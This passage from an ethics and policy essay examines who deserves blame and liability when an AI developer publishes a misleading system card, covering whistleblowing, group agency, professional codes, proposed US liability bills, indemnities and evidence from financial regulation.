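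Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* summarises a third account, by the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, in which reporting wrongdoing is an ordinary part of working in an organisation because its members depend on one another to do their jobs properly. This fits safety staff well in one respect, since an evaluator who reports a misleading card is doing her job and does not need to be heroic. Jing objects that the account assumes an organisation that is already open and working well. It is therefore less useful to an evaluator whose managers have decided to hide the result.

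Boisjoly's treatment after his testimony shows that speaking out can harm a person's position at work even when a presidential commission has asked for the evidence. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recounts that a Thiokol executive ordered colleagues to keep him isolated from NASA, although Boisjoly was officially coordinating the redesign of the seals. Allan McDonald, who had run the rocket-motor project, also testified and lost most of his staff. Thiokol called the changes a reorganisation, but the Los Angeles Times, in *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, found that explanation hard to believe. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave Boisjoly a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*.

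Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether risks like these make speaking out more than duty requires. They often do for a person who had no part in the wrong. Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 slightly weaken this excuse for staying silent for the employees they cover.

### Whether a company can deserve blame

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. These organisations can form judgements, act on them and deserve blame. On their view, an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the relevant considerations and has enough control to choose between the options.

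Their case relies partly on how group decisions work. The following example adapts one of Pettit's. An AI developer will call a model safe only if its cyberattack score is below the threshold, its biology score is too, and its safeguards work. Three reviewers vote separately on each point:

| Reviewer | Cyberattack score low enough? | Biology score low enough? | Safeguards work? | Reviewer's own view: is it safe? |
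|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the company announces that the model is safe, although all three reviewers think it is not. Nobody lied or miscounted, and the announcement follows from the company's rules and the votes. Pettit concludes that in such cases a group can be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is.

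Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this conclusion is premature. In the example, whether the reviewers are to blame depends on what they see. If each votes by email and never learns the result, it is hard to blame any of them for the announcement. If they read the announcement before it goes out, each knows that the company is about to say something she believes is false, and could ask the others whether they agree. The person who wrote the voting rule may also be at fault for not checking whether it could produce this result.

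Other philosophers doubt that companies can be moral agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manuel Velasquez argued that a firm cannot itself act. Thompson finds the dispute interesting but is unsure it matters in practice. Whether or not companies are moral agents, society can fine them or condemn their conduct, and individuals will feel the consequences.

Blaming the company does not reduce the blame its members deserve. List and Pettit themselves hold that people who carry out a group's decisions remain responsible for their own part. The editor who knowingly hid the 14 did the same thing for the same reasons whether or not the company is an agent. Blaming the company is useful because no individual's fault explains part of the harm, and because the company can pay compensation and change its procedures.

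Focusing on the organisation can also be a way to avoid naming the people responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson recounts that one of its co-chairs later said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the choice was understandable but harmful, because future officials learn less from a report that contains no judgement of anyone's decisions. Staff likewise learn less when a developer blames a misleading card on "process failures".

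### The moral crumple zone

An investigation that does look for individuals may blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields the technology and the company behind it.

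In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive when the car does most of the driving.

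The same thing could happen to the safety lead at an AI developer. Suppose an AI system summarises thousands of pages of test logs, and she has one hour to approve the summary before publication. If it omits the score of 14, outsiders will find her name on the approval, but they will have more trouble identifying the manager who gave her only an hour. AIhub adds that people in her position also prevent failures all the time by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, and that the technology gets the credit for the reliability. The safety lead may have caught 20 errors in earlier summaries without anyone outside her team hearing about them.

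Elish's warning is a reason to check the second, third and fourth premises before blaming the nearest person. The safety lead deserves little blame if she had no realistic way of finding the missing result and no power to delay publication, but more if she could have opened the logs and didn't bother. The editor who knew about the 14 and deleted it is not in a moral crumple zone, even if he is junior.

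### What the professional codes ask

Engineers have long tried to settle some of these questions in advance through codes of ethics. Early American codes gave modest weight to the public's interest. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that the electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting a client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. Modern codes put public safety first, and by that standard Lund should have kept thinking like an engineer.

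Three codes are especially relevant to AI staff. They come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing professionals; the IEEE, a large society of electrical and electronics engineers; and the NSPE, the American society of professional engineers.

| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Make no deliberately false or misleading claims; disclose a system's limitations and problems to the appropriate parties | Be honest and realistic in claims based on available data; correct errors | Include all relevant information in reports; do not omit a material fact |
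| Danger | Report signs of risk; going outside may be necessary if leaders do not act | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority |
| Main sanction | Loss of membership | Loss of membership | Loss of membership; state boards can separately discipline licensed engineers |

The NSPE code fits the editor's cut most closely, because it covers omitting a material fact even if every remaining word is true. The ACM is more cautious than the other two about reporting danger and warns that capricious or misguided reports can do harm. The codes are closer to De George's account than to Davis's, since they tie reporting mainly to danger. The NSPE's ethics board once considered the case of an engineer who complained about unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money on defence work,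 but didn't allege any danger to health or safety. The board decided that he had an ethical right to keep pressing the matter but no duty to.

These codes have little force against most people who work on AI safety claims. Luegenbiehl and Davis observed in 1992 that engineering societies generally did not enforce their codes, and that most American engineers had no licence to lose. Many states do not require a licence for engineers who work for manufacturers and other companies. Software engineers could once take a national licensing exam, but the body that ran it stopped offering it in 2019 after only 81 people had sat it. The evaluator needs no licence to test models, so no board can bar her from the work the way a medical board could bar a doctor. The ACM could expel her, but she does not have to belong to it. The editor may come from a communications department and have no connection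 with any of the three societies.

A professional code can change what people do even if nobody enforces it. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe a code as a kind of contract between professionals, who can serve a shared ideal better if they cooperate. An engineer who refuses to hide a test result achieves little if a colleague will hide it instead. If most engineers accept the same rule and expect one another to keep it, a manager may not find anyone else to hide the result, in which case the engineer can no longer truthfully say that someone else would have done it.

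## Arguments for and against wider personal liability

Professional codes have little force over most AI staff, so several writers and politicians want the law to do more. Tsetis makes the case most directly. His argument has four steps:

1. Fines on AI companies are small beside what the companies gain from taking risks.
2. The executives who take those risks receive a large part of the gains.
3. People act more carefully when they stand to lose something themselves.
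4. The law should therefore penalize those individuals as well as the company.

He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal, and he accepts that nobody can guarantee a safe system. He has money in Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies, and strict rules could cost him some of it, which makes his argument more credible. But he believes that personal accountability built trust in his supplements business and could build trust in AI too, so he may also expect to gain.

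The economist Dean Baker goes further in an article on Common Dreams, arguing that existing laws are enough if prosecutors are willing to use them and that the heads of AI companies should know they could go to prison. He compares them to drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for creating a danger even if they hit nobody. He is less clear about whether executives would have to know they were taking a risk. The comparison suggests they would, but he also writes that they should face severe consequences "if they mess up", which could cover an honest mistake.

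At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord as unenforceable, and Andy Kim called voluntary measures inadequate (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said that people who make a faulty product have to pay for the harm, which sounds like strict liability. In other remarks, he limited this to products made "in a reckless kind of way" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

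### The bills in Congress

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable, both criminally and civilly, for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a serious crime and lower than the recklessness Hawley spoke of.

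Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". But the summaries of the bill mention operators and developers, not executives. To put an executive in prison, prosecutors would have to treat her as a developer herself or charge her with helping the company commit its crime. The second option requires proof that she helped knowingly, so she could avoid conviction even if the company did not.

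The bill would penalize a developer like the one in the running example for releasing a model without safeguards, not for its misleading system card. The second test would still matter because a score of 14 on cyberattack tasks is good evidence that the company knew the model could hack.

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the only one of these bills reported to cover individuals explicitly. It would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers who recklessly violate it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Violations include developing prohibited systems but would not ordinarily include misleading the public about a permitted system.

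| Bill | Conduct it targets | Who would be liable | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Operators and developers; a sponsor says executives too | Announced October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or releasing prohibited systems | Companies, certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | In committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm caused by AI products | Companies | Introduced September 2025 |
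| GUARD Act | Chatbots that expose minors to sexual content or encourage self-harm | Companies | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Failing to keep the ability to shut a system down | Companies | In committee |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people can sue the companies over them (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The GUARD Act's criminal penalties also fall on companies (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its duties for large developers, protection for whistleblowers and reviews by registered outside evaluators, but mentions no penalties for executives.

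All the bills in the table lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the outcome uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign any bill.

### Making companies liable instead

Other reformers want to put more pressure on companies without singling out their staff. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, because the institute considers that an impossible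 burden when the company holds the evidence.

Under such a rule, the company would have to pay regardless of what its system card claimed, so nobody would need to find out who deleted a test result. But if the bank in the running example lost $30 million, its loss would fall far below the property-damage threshold, so the bank would still have to prove that the card misled it.

The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would adopt strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports his view that negligence law can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work and could restrict open-source development. It might also lead developers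 to compete with their own customers, presumably so that they could control how people use their models.

The new crime Slabe proposes would also apply only to companies. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed the harmful system, and internal use would count as deployment. Slabe allows a defence of reasonable precautions because convicting a developer that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. He argues that a company's conviction affects the people behind it, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers suffer. If he is right, part of what Tsetis wants is possible without charging any individual.

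### Testing the four steps

The claim that fines are small is true of the American frontier AI laws. California's maximum penalty for a misleading statement is $1 million, roughly 0.001% of the $81 billion or so that Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share sale. The claim is much less true of EU fines, which can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or of damages in a securities case, which can run into billions.

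A fine also has to account for the chance that the deception goes undetected. If releasing a model on time is worth $500 million to a company, and one in ten misleading cards is detected, the fine must exceed $5 billion to make the deception unprofitable on average. Legislators could raise fines that far for a very rich company. Low fines are therefore primarily a reason to raise fines, and personal liability becomes necessary only if the company could not pay enough or its managers would not be affected by the loss.

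How much a fine on the company affects its managers depends on how many shares they own. An executive with 2% of the shares loses about $20 million of their value if the company is fined $1 billion, unless she sold them before the deception came out. The editor in the running example might get a small bonus if the model is released on time. The second step of Tsetis's argument therefore supports liability for founders and highly paid executives much better than for ordinary staff.

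His evidence for the third step is his own experience. He writes that personal liability made him look for dangers not on any checklist and ensure that problems reached him early. This is plausible, but it is one successful founder's account, and somebody who hated the responsibility might have gone into another business.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth follows only if personal liability does more good than harm. The fourth step also depends on how large the gap in the law is. Tsetis points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally responsible, and contrasts this with decisions that endanger the public. The same anti-fraud rule covers false safety claims to investors, so an executive can be personally responsible for those too. The gap is widest for an executive who releases a dangerous model and describes it honestly.

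### Indemnities, insurance and exculpation

A person who is liable may not have to pay personally. Delaware law lets a company indemnify an officer or employee sued by outsiders, covering her legal costs, settlements and judgments, if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was not against the company's interests. The company can also advance her legal fees during the case, but an officer must promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to it.

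California goes further and requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they suffer by doing their job or obeying instructions. The duty applies even if the instruction was unlawful, unless the employee believed it was unlawful when obeying it. In the running example, the company would have to cover the editor's losses if the chief executive told him that the second test was invalid and he believed her, but not if he knew that the cut would deceive customers and that this was illegal.

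Most large companies buy insurance for their directors and officers. These policies exclude fraud, but usually only after a court has made a final finding of it, and most civil cases settle before then. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years of shareholder suits in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. California does not allow insurers to cover loss from an insured person's wilful act, whereas the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that insurance can cover fraud.

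Exculpation cancels a claim instead of paying it. A Delaware company's charter can release directors from damages for carelessness towards the company and its shareholders, and since 2022 it can do the same for certain senior officers. The officers' protection covers only claims that shareholders bring for themselves, not those brought on the company's behalf. The charter cannot release either group from liability for bad faith or knowing violations of law. Since exculpation applies only to duties owed to the company and its shareholders, it would not help anyone against the bank, the SEC or an attorney general.

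Suppose the bank sues the developer and the chief executive for fraud over its $30 million loss, and the case settles for $20 million. The company and its insurers would normally pay all of it. If the case instead went to trial and the jury found that the chief executive had known the card was misleading, she could owe the judgment herself and have to repay her legal fees, so she has a strong reason to settle.

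An executive cannot pass some consequences on to her company or an insurer, such as a prison sentence or an order like the one against Drizly's chief executive. The SEC usually requires defendants who settle to agree not to seek reimbursement or insurance for their penalties, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees. An indemnity also protects employees only if the company can pay. According to Kahn's newsletter, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026.

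Companies also try to shift their own liability to others. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider's contract that makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. The bank would already have some protection, because California does not let a party use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud.

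### Evidence from other fields

Nobody has measured whether personal liability makes AI safety claims more accurate, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The largest body of research is on American accounting rules. In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no reaction in share prices or trading when the statements came in, either for companies that certified on time or for those that did not.

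Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 banking companies under the same order and found that their shares gained roughly 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected. Outsiders have trouble valuing a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a CEO's signature at a bank than at a manufacturer. The same might be true of an AI developer, whose tests outsiders can hardly check. But both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the reports became more honest.

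*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) uses company data from 1987 to 2005. It found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was passed, and did so less afterwards. But after 2002 they did more to change the profits themselves, for example by cutting research spending to reach a target. The act also brought tougher rules for auditors and followed the Enron scandal, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from requiring executives to certify financial reports personally.

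The shift that Cohen and his colleagues found could also happen in AI. If executives had to certify that every published score was accurate, some developers would report more honestly, but others might choose easier tests. The developer in the running example could avoid the problem by never running the second test. A certificate would therefore have to cover how the company chose its tests as well as what it reported.

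Official reviews of the British Senior Managers Regime are favourable but rely heavily on what firms said about themselves. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms are unlikely to tell their regulator that its rules have failed. In its 2019 review of banks, however, the Financial Conduct Authority found that many had trouble explaining what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's burden on firms. The stated aim was to reduce paperwork, so the proposal is not evidence that personal responsibility had no effect.

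Corporate security chiefs are probably the nearest comparison to AI safety staff. Proofpoint, a security company, surveys 1,600 of them each year. The share who worried about personal liability rose from 62% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024, and the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief between the two surveys. The increase is small, and most were already worried before the suit, perhaps because a jury had convicted Uber's security chief in 2022. In the 2024 survey, 72% said they would not join a company that offered no liability insurance.

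In 2024 BlackFog, another security company, polled security leaders in the United States and Britain, and 70% said that reports of personal liability had given them a worse opinion of the job. About a third said they would suffer inside the company if they reported failures and might face prosecution if they did not. However, 41% said that boards were taking security more seriously, though only 10% had received more money for it. These are opinions from people whom security vendors chose to ask, and they do not show how many resigned. They suggest that prosecuting a security chief can worry the profession without providing the resources to do the job better.

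### Objections and replies

A common objection is that liability would slow AI development. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would hold back American companies in their race with China, and compares Hawley's plan to blaming a carmaker when a robber uses its car to escape. The comparison has some force against liability for everything that users do with a model, but it does not fit false safety claims, because a carmaker that hides a failed brake test is responsible for its own deception, whoever is driving. Under a penalty for lying, a company could still build and release a risky model if it described the risk accurately.

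A better objection is that companies would publish less. Employees who could be liable for each sentence would prefer vague ones, and lawyers would add warnings to the rest. This would be a loss. At the September hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies to tell the public more about their models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. Laws such as SB 53 partly answer the objection by requiring some disclosure, so that silence is also risky. But they cannot make a company disclose an experiment that no rule mentions. A narrow standard of fault would help more, because an evaluator who honestly misread an experiment would face little risk of liability.

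Personal liability might also lead executives to avoid learning about safety problems. Tsetis reports the opposite reaction, but that reaction makes most sense under a rule that penalizes people for harm they failed to prevent. The objection is much stronger against a rule that punishes only those who knew a claim was false than against one that requires reasonable steps to find out.

The surveys of security chiefs suggest that wider liability might lead some safety staff to leave, and Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone helps explain how others could be blamed for decisions made above them. Supporters of wider liability can reply that experienced people also leave companies that ignore them, and that a safety lead has more influence if the chief executive could be liable for overruling her. That reply works only if the new liability falls mainly on the chief executive.

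Finally, prosecutors might choose their targets for political reasons. Baker, who raises this problem himself, expects that President Trump's Justice Department would prosecute an AI company mainly to obtain a payoff for dropping the case, so he would rely on the states instead. That would spread the power among more people, but the temptation would remain, because most state attorneys general are elected politicians and suing a famous chief executive attracts attention. A vague offence increases the danger, since almost any AI executive "had reason to know" about some risk. If the offence required a knowing lie, a prosecutor would need a false statement and evidence that the defendant knew it was false.

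### Comparing designs

These objections apply to some rules much more than to others:

| Design | Who could be liable in the running example | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing deception only, by anyone | The editor or the chief executive, if they knew that the card would mislead | Honest staff can publish freely, and prosecutors have less discretion | Executives gain from not knowing |
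| Senior signatories only | The chief executive | Junior staff do not become scapegoats | A dishonest editor is not covered |
| Reasonable steps by a named manager | The chief executive or head of safety, if nobody checked the card against the logs | Ignorance is no longer safe | Every omission looks obvious in hindsight |
| Protection for prompt correction | Nobody who corrected an honest error in time | Staff have a reason to admit mistakes | People may publish first and check later |
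| Recovery of executives' bonuses | The chief executive, without proof of fault | Indemnities and insurance matter less | Founders hardly notice a lost bonus |

A rule limited to knowing deception would have to cover wilful blindness and half-truths, such as a model card made misleading by an editor's cut. Even then, it would add little for a bank that lost money by relying on the card, because the bank can already sue for fraud. It would add more where nobody relied on the card or lost money, because a public authority could act before any harm occurred.

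A senior signatory could certify what she did to check the card as well as what it contains. She could declare, for example, that she asked the people who ran the tests whether there were any others. In the running example, asking the evaluator this would have revealed the 14. If the chief executive signed without asking, her declaration would be false, and a claimant would not have to prove that she had seen the number. If she asked and the editor lied to her, she would have a good defence. A civil penalty seems enough for a careless signature, with prison reserved for a knowing lie.

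Protection for corrections reduces the incentive to hide mistakes, which the other designs can strengthen. Suppose the editor cut the result by mistake and discovers a month later that the second test was valid. He faces a $100,000 penalty if the error comes to light, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find it. Staying silent costs him $20,000 on average, while owning up costs $100,000. If a prompt correction cancels the penalty, owning up becomes cheaper than staying silent.

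American perjury law has a similar rule. A federal statute lets a witness who admits a lie during the same proceeding avoid prosecution, but most courts require the admission to come before the lie has affected the case and before its exposure looks likely. An AI law could set similar limits and exclude people who meant to deceive from the start. It should cancel the penalty but not the bank's claim for its loss, because otherwise the bank would pay for the editor's mistake.

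Recovering bonuses would be simpler, and SEC rules already provide a model. They require listed companies to take back certain incentive pay from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives were not at fault, and forbid the companies to compensate them for the loss. Extending this to safety claims would require a clear trigger, such as a regulator's finding that a card omitted a result above the threshold. The editor and the evaluator would keep their pay, but a chief executive who had tied her staff's bonuses to the release date would lose her own bonus.
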